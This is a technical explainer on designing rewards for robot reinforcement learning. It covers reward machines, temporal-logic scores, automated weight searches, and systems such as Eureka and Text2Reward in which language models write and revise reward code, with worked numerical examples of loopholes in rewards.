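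In a second task, the robot had to pass several locations in a line and received a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. The separate policies did best, reaching the end in fewer than 90 time steps. With counterfactual experience, the robot reached it in about 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably. This method can only relabel events that the robot experiences, and the robot rarely got far enough for any relabeled version to include the reward.

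Toro Icarte and colleagues also generated a potential automatically from the reward machine, by treating each transition as a single action and computing how much reward was available from each state. This sped up two of their three methods on grids but didn't help on tasks with continuous motion. One likely reason is that the potential changes only when the machine changes state, so an arm moving a brick 30 centimeters to the scale gets no guidance on the way.

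### Writing the order as a formula

Temporal logic can describe an order more compactly. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some time from now on", $\mathbf{G}$ for "at all times from now on" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". Li, Vasile and Belta's TLTL and Jothimurugan and colleagues' SPECTRL are two specification languages of this kind for reinforcement learning. In the notation of standard temporal logic, the instruction "weigh the brick, then stack it" becomes

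$$\mathbf{F}\,\big(\text{weighed} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{stacked}\big)$$

This formula means that the brick is on the scale at some time, and on the second brick at that time or later. It allows the brick to be stacked before it is weighed as well. To forbid that, the designer would add $\neg\text{stacked} \;\mathbf{U}\; \text{weighed}$, which means "not stacked until weighed".

A formula is either true or false for a given episode, so on its own it gives another sparse reward. To distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, a program can replace each test with a margin that is positive when the test is passed. For example, let $w_t$ be 1 minus the brick's distance from the scale in centimeters, and let $q_t$ be 1 minus its distance from its place on the second brick. "And" becomes the smaller of two scores, and "at some time" becomes the largest score over the remaining time steps:

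$$\rho = \max_{t} \; \min\Big( w_t, \; \max_{t' \ge t} q_{t'} \Big)$$

The inner maximum covers only time steps from $t$ onward, and this is what enforces the order. Four episodes would get these scores:

| What the arm does | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighs the brick, then puts it 0.2 cm from its place | 0.8 |
| Weighs the brick, then gets within 1.5 cm of its place | −0.5 |
| Weighs the brick, then gets within 4 cm of its place | −3 |
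| Stacks the brick perfectly but never brings it within 30 cm of the scale | −29 |

The formula has no weights, but units have a similar effect. If one test used centimeters and another used degrees, the formula would take the minimum of the two raw numbers, and rescaling either one could change which condition the robot works on. The formula also gives one score for the whole episode, so the critic still has to learn which movements contributed to it. A reward machine can give rewards during the episode, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that software can translate temporal logic specifications into reward machines.

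Taking the minimum can also exaggerate progress. Parac and colleagues combined progress estimates this way for conditions with several parts and found that the resulting reward was sometimes misleading. Suppose a robot has to find a red triangle and is standing between a red circle and a blue triangle. It is close to something red and close to a triangle, so both estimates and their minimum are high, even though the nearest red triangle may be across the room.

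### Machines written by language models

Until recently, an expert had to write the machine and the labeling function for each task. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write both. The model receives a description and a picture of the environment and writes the machine as a list of states, transitions and rewards. It also writes a short Python function to test for each event. For several rounds, a second model critiques the draft and the first revises it. A person can comment in ordinary language at any point.

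The model also generates a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key". Another network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which the policy receives instead of a state label. Similar instructions produce similar numbers, so the policy can reuse what it learned in one task when a related stage appears in another. In one demonstration on a grid, a policy trained on two tasks completed a third that combined familiar stages, without further training.

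The robot experiments used five simulated tasks from Meta-World, including placing a puck on a shelf and pushing a box with a stick. On most of them, arms trained with the machine succeeded more often than arms trained with only a sparse reward. But a person had to rescale the reward values in all of the Meta-World machines, because the first values led arms to grasp the object without taking it anywhere. GPT-4o had got the order of the stages right, and the events didn't need changing.

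The final Meta-World machine pays 0.20 for getting near the object, 0.40 for grasping it, 0.80 for bringing it near the goal, and 1.50 for success. Setbacks cost the robot points. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give two conditions under which such rewards leave the best policy unchanged: no loop may have a positive total, and the final reward must exceed everything a robot can collect without finishing. They state that all of their machines avoid positive loops. The Meta-World machine as printed does not. Dropping the object costs 0.40 and returns the machine to its first state, so a robot that approaches, grasps and drops the object ends up with

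$$0.20 + 0.40 - 0.40 = 0.20$$

and can start again. The intermediate rewards add up to 1.40 without a loop, just below the final 1.50, and a single loop raises them to 1.60. Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't report any arm that learned to exploit this, and a penalty of 0.60 for dropping the object would fix the sum. A program could check for such loops automatically, since the machine is only a short list of numbers.

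Even a penalty that exactly matches the bonus isn't quite potential-based shaping, because discounting makes the later penalty smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that receives 0.40 for a grasp and loses 0.40 twenty steps later still gains about 0.07 in discounted reward. The exact formula prevents this by subtracting a small amount at every step of holding, the −0.0025 in the first table.

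Mistakes in the order itself appear to be less common. Parac and colleagues had a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 behaved exactly like an expert's, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events instead of writing its own, all 120 were correct. The task descriptions were short and precise, such as "Place the cube into the drawer and open the window." Vaguer descriptions would probably lead to more errors. Parac and colleagues trained their policies with the expert's machines, so they didn't measure how generated machines affect the trained policies.

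### When the events come from images

A correct machine still needs a way to detect which events have happened. The functions that GPT-4o wrote for *ARM-FM* read them from the simulator's state, while Parac and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect them in camera images. Because the machine keeps its state between time steps, one false report that the drawer is open moves it to the next stage, and the robot is rewarded for the wrong stage from then on. A false-report rate of 2% per time step gives a 64% chance of at least one such error in 50 steps.

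To fix this, they keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the drawer has just opened, and the model reports 90% of open drawers and 10% of closed drawers as open. After one report of an open drawer, the probability that the drawer is open is 32%. A second report in a row raises it above 80%. The robot receives the reward in proportion to this probability, and loses it if later images contradict the earlier ones. The program also uses knowledge about the environment, for example that a locked drawer can't be open.

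They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with policies trained entirely on recorded data. The table shows how often the arm completed each task. In the first column of results, there is no machine, and the vision-language model judges only whether the whole task is complete.

| Task | No machine | Machine that trusts every label | Machine with probabilities | Machine with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
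| Open the drawer and the window | 73% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 2% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0% | 53% | 73% | 72% |
| Close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 9% | 16% | 53% | 97% |

On the simplest task, a machine that treated every label as correct did worse than no machine. On the other three, dividing the task into stages helped even with unreliable labels. Keeping probabilities made up for nearly all of the errors on every task except the last, which depends on recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window, the events the model recognized least reliably. Setting the probabilities also requires knowing how often the model is wrong about each event, which Parac and colleagues estimated from a small set of correctly labeled recordings.

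## Setting the weights automatically

Even when a reward specifies the order of the stages, someone still has to choose its weights. *HLO-AMP* (2026), a method for legged robots that walk and handle objects, uses a staged reward as one of eleven terms in a weighted sum. Other terms penalize foot slip, high joint torques and abrupt changes of action, and the weights range in size from 0.0005 to 10. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) states that there is no systematic procedure for tuning such weights and terms, and proposes constraints instead.

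If a person or a language model has already supplied the terms, only a short list of numbers is unknown, and a program can search for them.

### Searching in an outer loop

The most direct method repeats what designers do by hand:

1. Choose a value for each weight.
2. Train a policy from scratch with the resulting reward.
3. Run the trained policy many times and score it with the success test.
4. Use the scores so far to choose new weights, and go back to step 2.

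The score in step 3 can't be the return, because doubling every weight doubles the return for exactly the same behavior.

The main problem is cost. The brick-stacking reward had four weights, and a designer might add a fifth to penalize jerky movements. Trying four values for each gives

$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

combinations, and each one requires a full training run. At almost 9 hours per run on 16 real robots, about the most that Popov and colleagues' task would need, the full set would take about a year, and a sixth weight would make it four years. Simulators are much faster, but training results also depend on the random starting parameters, so a fair comparison needs several runs per combination.

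Practical searches therefore test a small fraction of the combinations and use the results to decide where to look next.

### AutoRL

Google researchers published two large searches of this kind, in 2018 and 2019, before the field began using language models. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to drive through buildings using a laser scanner. For the task of reaching a given point, the reward had six terms: a penalty for each time step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival. The success test was whether the robot arrived.

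AutoRL, a program by Chiang and colleagues, ran 1,000 trials, up to 100 in parallel. The first 100 used random weights. After that, an evolutionary algorithm chose new weights based on the completed trials. Each trial trained a policy for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours. AutoRL then kept the best reward and searched for the best network size in the same way. The researchers report that training 1,000 policies took 12 days.

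| Task | Score | Hand-tuned | AutoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | Success test in training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Reach a point | Success rate in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Follow a path | Success test in training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Follow a path | Success rate in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

These gains include the effect of the network search. They are much smaller in the new buildings, perhaps partly because the robot had more time there. The AutoRL policy drove smoothly forward, while the hand-tuned policy kept switching between forward and reverse. The switching made its paths longer, and the scanner couldn't see obstacles behind the robot.

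For path following, Chiang and colleagues used the search to set the weights, the distance between waypoints, and how close the robot had to get for a waypoint to count. The robot followed paths well only after they added the last two to the search.

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) applied AutoRL to four simulated bodies that had to walk or stand up, again training up to 1,000 policies per search. In the most striking result, a humanoid trained with automatically chosen reward weights scored 489% higher on distance traveled than one trained with the standard reward and automatically tuned learning settings, such as the learning rate. The 489% compares the two automatic methods, both of which also beat the hand-tuned version. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, searching for weights beat tuning the learning settings on only two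 of the four tasks.

In the standing-up experiment by Faust and colleagues, few policies reached the target height of about 1.4 meters. Many stopped at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 meters, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A yes-or-no success test would have scored all of these as failures, so the researchers used height as the score. Tasks with several stages present the same difficulty. For brick stacking, a search could count completed stages, but it might then favor weights that produce reliable grasping and nothing else.

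### Fewer and cheaper trials

Later searches need far fewer full training runs. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) used an algorithm called DEHB, which trains many candidates briefly and only the promising ones for longer. Runs lasted a ninth, a third or all of the normal number of steps.

One of their tasks, a simulated robot arm wiping dirt off a table, had seven reward weights, which they searched for together with seven learning settings. Trying four values for each reward weight would alone give 16,384 combinations. The search used as many training steps as 80 full runs and took about 120 hours. Searching for weights and settings together significantly improved results on the wiping task and on a walking humanoid, and gave competitive results on two other tasks. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that the best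 reward depends on the learning algorithm and its settings.

Short runs are riskier when a task has several stages. After a ninth of the training, a brick-stacking arm may have learned only to grasp. At that point, a reward that will leave the arm holding the brick forever can look as good as, or better than, one that will lead to stacking.

Bayesian optimization is another way to save runs. The program fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and their scores. For any untested weights, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tests the weights with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) uses Bayesian optimization in reward design to reduce the number of simulations.

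*PRISM* (2026) uses it for a two-armed robot without training a policy. Instead, a planner simulates possible movements and chooses among them using a weighted sum of costs. New weights take effect immediately, so testing them takes one episode instead of a full training run. However, the robot has to keep planning while it works, whereas running a trained policy only requires evaluating a network.

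Any of these searches can find weights that suit only the situations used for scoring. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by using a separate validation score to choose the shaping parameters.

### Adjusting the weights during training

A program can also change the weights while the policy is learning, so that one training run is enough. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, write the reward as

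$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z\,f(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $f$ is a shaping reward supplied by a designer, and $z$ is its weight. In the full method, $z$ comes from a network and can differ between states and actions. The policy learns to maximize $\tilde r$, while the program adjusts $z$ to maximize $r$ alone. This is bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another.

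The program alternates between the two. It first updates the policy's parameters to new values $\theta'$, and then estimates how a slightly larger $z$ would have changed the true return $J$ through that update:

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \nabla_{\theta'} J \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{dz}$$

In one of the three versions of the method, $d\theta'/dz$ is proportional to the change that the shaping reward alone would make to the policy. The weight therefore goes up if this change would increase the true return, and down if it would reduce it.

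Hu and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 time steps. In one experiment, they deliberately used a harmful shaping reward, which penalized the cart for moving the pole back toward the vertical. Simply adding this reward gave poor results throughout training. With adjustable weights, two versions of the method kept the pole up for about 180 steps, and the third for about 130. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a useful reward. But learning was faster with a single weight for all states than with the network. The network was better when the shaping reward was helpful on one side of the vertical and harmful on the other.

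This takes much less computation than 1,000 separate runs, although each update needs extra computation. But the method works only if the true reward already varies. On the pole task, the cart learns from every fall. With a sparse reward for brick stacking, the true return is zero until the arm first stacks a brick, and so is its estimated gradient. The program therefore has no basis for changing the weights when the arm most needs help.

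Other methods change the weights on a schedule. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) uses hand-set weights between 0.2 and 100 for the terms of different stages, and switches to fixed reward scales once a robot has completed stage 6 in five episodes in a row. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), a language model helps adjust the weights based on the current and past weights and the mean and variance of the return from each term.

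### Fitting the weights to a ranking

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to choose a weight, and the same may be true of language models. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) had GPT-4 write a reward function with adjustable numbers, then used GPT-4's rankings of the robot's attempts to set those numbers.

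The program pauses training regularly, for example every 10,000 steps. It takes five rollouts from the current policy and, if the algorithm stores past experience, five more from that store. The program ranks the rollouts by the current reward, and GPT-4 ranks them using a text that lists the value of each reward feature at the end of each rollout. Ten rollouts give 45 pairs. The program collects the pairs on which the two rankings disagree and adds an equal number on which they agree, so that the new weights don't undo rankings that were already right.

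It then looks for weights that make GPT-4's preferences more probable under this formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A} + e^{\beta R_B}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of the two rollouts, and $\beta$, here 0.9, sets how strictly the preferences should follow the rewards. A finite value allows for some mistakes by GPT-4, which often misjudged small numerical differences.

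Suppose a robot has to open a drawer. In rollout A, it just keeps touching the handle, which earns 10 for reaching and 0 for pulling. In rollout B, it pulls the drawer a little and then slips off, which earns 6 for reaching and 3 for pulling. GPT-4 prefers B:

| Weight on reaching | Weight on pulling | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 29% |
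| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 86% |

The program tries many random changes to the weights and keeps a change only if it reduces the number of disagreements. Zeng and colleagues describe the same failure in their experiments, where the robot stayed at the handle because the reward for reaching was too high and clumsy pulling made it lose contact. GPT-4 gave higher ranks to rollouts with more pulling, so the program increased the weight on pulling.

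The robot may fail even when the rankings agree, so this part of the method still requires a success test. If the success rate is below a threshold, GPT-4 suggests which number to raise or lower. The program uses only the direction of the suggestion and searches for a new value that keeps the rankings in agreement.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks. On five of the six from ManiSkill2, it did about as well as rewards written by experts. On the sixth, pushing a chair, its success rate reached 84%, while the expert reward peaked at 35%. GPT-4's original weights gave 69% on the chair task but only about 1% on picking up a cube. The rankings alone raised the success rate on the chair task to 74%, and the suggestions alone raised it to 76%. These differences are small compared with the spread of 10 to 16 points between runs.

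On the other three tasks, Zeng and colleagues compared their method with Eureka, which searches over whole reward programs. Both methods learned to open a cabinet, but only theirs learned to open a door and a pair of scissors, with success rates of 100% and 95%. The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage, though, because its policies trained for only 5 epochs before each revision, and Zeng and colleagues observe that visible progress often took hundreds or thousands of epochs.

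The method also has two limitations on long tasks. GPT-4 receives only the final values, which don't show whether the robot did the stages in the right order. The weights also shift from reaching to grasping to carrying as the robot learns, so a new policy trained only with the final weights may not do as well.

### Adjusted weights on longer tasks

More recent work combines weight adjustment with a reward that already enforces the stages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, tested this on nine simulated tasks, including stacking three cubes and putting an object in a drawer. Each stage $k$ has several conditions, such as the gripper's position and orientation. The progress score is

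$$S_k = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_{k,j}\,c_{k,j}}{\sum_j w_{k,j}}$$

where $c_{k,j}$ is the cost for failing to meet condition $j$, and $w_{k,j}$ is its weight. The robot receives a progress reward only when it beats its best score so far in that stage, so waiting earns nothing. Completing a stage and completing the task bring separate bonuses. GPT-5.5 adjusts the weights based on the success rate and on how well the robot meets each condition, but it can't change the conditions themselves. If the success rate falls too far below its previous best, the program stops the run and starts another with new settings.

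The policy first learns to imitate a planner's successful runs. Reinforcement learning then adds limited corrections to its actions.

| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch with the staged reward | 0% |
| Imitation only | 25% |
| Imitation, then corrections learned from a sparse reward | 36% |
| Imitation, then corrections learned from the staged reward | 82% |

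Without imitation, the robot often met the orientation conditions while moving away from the target, so the terms within a stage still competed even though the stage structure was good. The staged reward became useful only when the policy could already do part of the task. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version with fixed weights, so it is unknown how much the adjustments contributed.

Developing the policies for all nine tasks took 123 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for Eureka, whose policies averaged 13%. Most of the 123 hours went into the planner's runs and the reinforcement learning.

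### When a term is missing

No choice of weights can make up for a missing term. Suppose the brick-stacking reward has terms for being near the brick, lifting it and stacking it, but none for carrying it to its place:

| Situation | Near | Lifted | Stacked | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted brick 30 cm from its place | 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2$ |
| Lifted brick 5 cm from its place | 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2$ |

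The two rewards are equal for all values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, so no search over the weights can guide the arm toward the second brick. The arm might still get there by chance.

If the reward lacks a term for something the success test requires, even luck and unlimited training are not enough. For example, if the reward for the weighing task has no term for the scale, a policy earns the stacking reward sooner by skipping the scale, under any weights that make stacking worthwhile. In a search over 1,024 combinations, essentially every trained policy would then fail the success test, and the scores would not show that the scale was the problem.

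Bilevel methods have a similar limitation. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) criticizes Hu and colleagues' method for requiring a useful shaping reward to start from, and proposes learning the shaping reward itself. Zeng and colleagues' program also can't add a feature that GPT-4 left out of the original code. GPT-4 ranks the rollouts by the features in that code, so the omission doesn't show up in the rankings.

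## Language models that write reward code

A language model can add new terms to a reward function by rewriting its code, while a search over weights can only adjust the terms already there. Three systems from 2023 gave the model increasing freedom over the reward function. In Language to Rewards, the model chooses numbers for ready-made terms. In Text2Reward, it writes the whole function. Eureka goes further and trains a policy with every function the model writes, so that the model can improve the best one.

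### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the reward a fixed form, a weighted sum of costs:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$. If a robot dog's body should be 0.7 meters high, for example, $r_i$ is the current height minus 0.7. The function $n_i$ turns this difference into a penalty, which is 0 when the robot meets the target. The researchers wrote these functions in advance. GPT-4 chooses which ones to use and sets their targets and weights.

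GPT-4 writes the reward code in two steps. Given the instruction to make a robot dog stand on two feet, it first fills in a template describing the motion, for example that the body should pitch upward at 90 degrees and its center should be 0.7 meters high. A second prompt then has it translate the description into calls to ready-made functions, such as `set_torso_rewards(height=0.7, pitch=np.deg2rad(90))`. GPT-4 made more mistakes without the description. When the task was to open a drawer, its code often rewarded the drawer being open but left out the reward for first moving the hand to the handle.

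As in *PRISM*, a planner chooses the actions instead of a trained policy, so a user can correct the robot while watching it. Yu and colleagues report that the system reliably completed 90% of 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a human-like hand. A system in which GPT-4 combined predefined skills completed 50%. A real arm succeeded in seven of ten attempts to pick up an apple, seven of ten to pick up a Rubik's cube, and eight of ten to open a drawer.

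For multi-step tasks, the main limitation is that the reward can't change over time. To get an apple into a drawer, a user gave four instructions in turn: open the drawer, put the apple inside, release it and move the hand away, and close the drawer. The user therefore supplied the stages and decided when each was complete.

### Writing the whole function

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the template. GPT-4 receives an instruction, a list of useful mathematical functions, and a compact description of the environment as Python classes, which name quantities such as the gripper's position. It returns a complete reward function, which can contain conditions as well as sums. The system then runs the code and sends any error messages back to GPT-4 for repair, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

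The prompt can also include an expert's reward for a similar task, and this example changed the structure of what GPT-4 wrote. Without it, GPT-4 simply added up the rewards for all the stages. With it, GPT-4 separated the stages with conditions. In simplified form, the two versions of a lifting reward look like this:

```
# without an example
reward = reach + grasp + lift

# with an example
if not grasped:
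    reward = reach
else:
    reward = 1 + lift
```

The version with conditions usually trained better policies. Telling GPT-4 to use stages, without showing it an example, was not enough. But examples could also make its rewards worse. On a door-opening task, the reward written with an example had no term for the door's movement, and the policy learned more slowly than with the reward written without an example.

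On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert rewards or better, in both success rate and learning speed. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 write rewards for six new movements, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They watched 100 rollouts of each movement and counted at least 94 as successful.

Stacking one cube on another was harder, and GPT-4's first attempts didn't solve it reliably, with or without an example. The researchers watched a video of the trained policy, looked at its learning curve, and described in ordinary language what had gone wrong. After at most two rounds of feedback, the success rate of policies trained with the example-based rewards rose from zero to nearly 100%. Rewards written without an example improved much less. The experiment used only three programs of each kind, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves, although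 they followed a rule of not looking at the code. Each round also requires new training, which took between half an hour and 10 hours on tasks from the same simulator.

With policies trained this way, a real Franka Panda arm also picked up and stacked cubes, using a depth camera to estimate where they were.

### A policy for every draft

Eureka replaces the person watching the video with measurements. Ma and colleagues describe a loop that works as follows:

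1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task, and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
3. The system trains one policy with each function that runs.
4. The success test scores the policies, and the function behind the best one wins the round.
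5. GPT-4 receives the winning function and a log of its training, and writes 16 revised versions. The loop then continues from step 3.

A search consists of five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task. That adds up to as many as 400 policies:

$$5 \text{ searches} \times 5 \text{ rounds} \times 16 \text{ functions} = 400$$

Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task could take up to five days.

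Writing 16 reward programs at once protects the search against faulty code. Even if half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash would be 1 in 65,536. On every task, at least one program in the first round ran.

The log most clearly distinguishes Eureka from a search over weights. Each reward function has to return its individual terms as well as their total, and the log lists the value of every term alongside the success rate at ten points during training. The terms can suggest why a policy failed, which the success rate alone can't show. If a term stays constant, training can't improve it, and a term much larger than the rest may outweigh them. The prompt describes both patterns and suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping the term. GPT-4 receives only the latest winning reward function and its log.

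### One edit of a reward program

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, two simulated hands have to pick up a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. This search started from a reward written by an expert instead of one written by GPT-4. Let $d_R$ be the sum of the distances from the five right fingertips to the kettle's handle, $d_L$ the same sum for the left hand and the bucket's handle, and $x$ the distance from the spout to the bucket. The expert's reward was

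$$r = 1 + u - d_R - d_L, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 2x & \text{if } d_R < 0.7 \text{ and } d_L < 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two distance terms bring the hands to the handles, and $u$ then brings the spout to the bucket. The log showed these values, averaged over many simulated copies of the task:

| Quantity | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.00 | 0.04 |
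| $d_R$ | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| $d_L$ | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The hands moved closer to the handles, but the left hand stayed too far away on average for $u$ to count. GPT-4 commented that $u$ was small and the success rate close to zero. The best of its revisions was

$$r = 5u - 3\big(1 - e^{-0.1\,d_R}\big) - 2\big(1 - e^{-0.1\,d_L}\big)$$

with $u = 1 - 2x$ under the same condition as before. The prompt advises rewriting the entire function when the success rate is always near zero, but GPT-4 kept the structure and changed the numbers and the shape of the distance terms.

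To see the effect, suppose that distances are in meters, that the right hand is in place with $d_R = 0.4$, and that the left hand is just reaching the bucket's handle:

| Situation | Expert's reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand slightly too far away ($d_L = 0.71$), spout 30 cm from the bucket | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Left hand in place ($d_L = 0.69$), spout 30 cm from the bucket | −0.19 | 1.75 |
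| Left hand in place ($d_L = 0.69$), spout 5 cm from the bucket | 0.31 | 4.25 |

The expert's reward fell when the left hand moved into place. The term $u$ is negative whenever the spout is more than 25 centimeters from the bucket, so the hands scored higher by staying just outside the threshold. The same kind of gap kept the brick in the arm's grip. The revision moves the limit to 50 centimeters, which turns the penalty into a large gain. GPT-4 didn't mention the negative values, so it may have fixed the problem without identifying it.

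The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. (The log's near-zero rate comes from a single training run, while the final evaluation used several.) However, the success test checks only that the spout is within 5 centimeters of the bucket, not whether any water has left the kettle, so the 91% measures how often the hands bring the two objects together.

### Eureka against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and included running and opening a cabinet. The other 20 required two human-like hands. The team compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards were at least as good on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. Ma and colleagues say that Eureka outperformed experts on 83% of the tasks, so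 their figure appears to include ties.

They also report an average improvement of 52%, based on a score that compares each reward with two others:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{expert} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Here "sparse" is the result of training with the success test itself as the reward. Matching an expert who beats the sparse reward gives a score of 1. The average uses task scores limited to between 0 and 3, because the few tasks on which Eureka did much better would otherwise have dominated it.

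The reported results use the best of Eureka's five searches, so a user who ran only one search should expect worse results. But the learning settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which probably lowered Eureka's results.

One of the outliers was the cabinet task, in which a robot arm pulls a drawer open. A generated reward scored about 12 there. It has the form

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 20d} + e^{-20(f_1 + f_2)} + e^{20z}$$

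where $d$ is the gripper's distance from the handle, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the distances of its two fingers, and $z$ is how far the drawer is open. With the drawer closed, the reward is at most 3 per time step. At the 0.39 required by the success test, the last term alone is about 2,440. This makes holding a closed drawer pointless by comparison, as raising the last weight would, but the exponential also gives the arm a smooth path. If $z$ is in meters, the first 5 centimeters of opening already add 1.7.

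Ma and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Two rounds of 16 functions gave better results than one round of 32, so revising helped more than writing more first drafts. When the log contained only the success test, without the individual terms, the average score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for robots with more joints. They report this comparison only for the Isaac tasks, not for the two-handed ones.

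### When every candidate scores zero

The search can choose the best of 16 candidates only if their scores differ. They usually do on eight of the nine Isaac tasks, because success is measured on a scale. A humanoid that stumbles forward for two meters scores higher than one that falls over at once. Nearly all the two-handed tasks have a yes-or-no test. Stacking two blocks, for example, counts only if both blocks are close to their goals and at the right heights, so a policy that grasps a block but never stacks it scores the same as one that doesn't move.

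Suppose that each reward function has a certain chance of producing a policy that succeeds at least occasionally, and that revisions are no better than first drafts until one of them succeeds. The search then has these chances of finding nothing:

| Chance per function | All 16 in the first round score zero | All 80 in a search score zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | almost never |
| 5% | 44% | 2% |
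| 1% | 85% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 92% |

As a task gets longer, each generated function is less likely to succeed, because it has to get every stage right. If every function scores zero, the search picks a winner arbitrarily. GPT-4 still receives the values of the reward terms, and the kettle example shows that these can be enough for a good revision. But that search started from a reward that already had all the important terms.

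The terms can't replace the success test for choosing the best reward function, either, because each function defines its own terms on its own scale. A value of 0.8 in one function may mean less progress than 0.3 in another. Like the results of a short training run, the log can also look equally good for an arm that will hold its brick forever and one that is about to learn stacking.

Later results on longer tasks are consistent with this concern. Eureka's policies averaged only 13% in the tests of SUN, although that figure doesn't show how often the scores were all zero.

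If no success test exists, a person can judge the attempts instead. Ma and colleagues tried this while training a simulated humanoid to run. After each attempt, a person described the movement in a sentence or two and GPT-4 revised the reward. The first reward produced forward squat jumps, the second a duck walk with a low torso, and the third hopping on one foot. One revision silently dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. In a comparison of videos, most of 20 students preferred the resulting gait to the slightly faster one produced by the best automatic reward. A person can recognize partial progress that a yes-or-no test misses, but has to watch every attempt, which would be impractical for 400 policies.

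### Pen spinning also needed a curriculum

Eureka's most difficult demonstration was a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The hand has to turn the pen through a fixed sequence of orientations. Each time the pen gets close enough to one, the next becomes the target, and reaching all of them in a row completes a cycle.

Ma and colleagues first used Eureka to find a reward for turning a pen to random target orientations, and trained a policy with it. They then continued training the policy with the same reward, but with the targets in the order required for spinning the pen. The policy learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained from scratch on the spinning sequence didn't complete a single cycle, and neither did the policy trained only on random orientations.

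The reward was the same in both training phases, so it can't explain the difference. The hand practiced in a different order, which was chosen by the researchers, not GPT-4. Similarly, when Popov and colleagues worked on brick stacking, an unchanged reward began to work once some episodes started with the brick in the gripper. A search that judges each reward by training from scratch could therefore reject one that would work well with a better starting policy.

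### Checking a reward before training

Eureka spends most of its compute training policies on rewards that turn out to be bad. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to reject such rewards before training. Their system, CARD, has GPT-4 write a single reward function and trains a policy with it. It then revises the function twice, using a log similar to Eureka's and details of the rollouts with the highest and lowest returns.

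CARD keeps the rollouts from earlier training and knows which of them succeeded. It uses each revised function to recalculate the rewards in these recordings, which takes almost no time compared with training. Ideally, every success should have a higher return per time step than every failure:

$$\min_{\text{successes } i} \frac{G_i}{T_i} \; > \; \max_{\text{failures } j} \frac{G_j}{T_j}$$

Here $G$ is the return under the new reward and $T$ is the number of time steps. In practice, CARD accepts a function that ranks enough of the successes above the failures. Otherwise, CARD skips training and reports to GPT-4 which recordings the function ranked in the wrong order.

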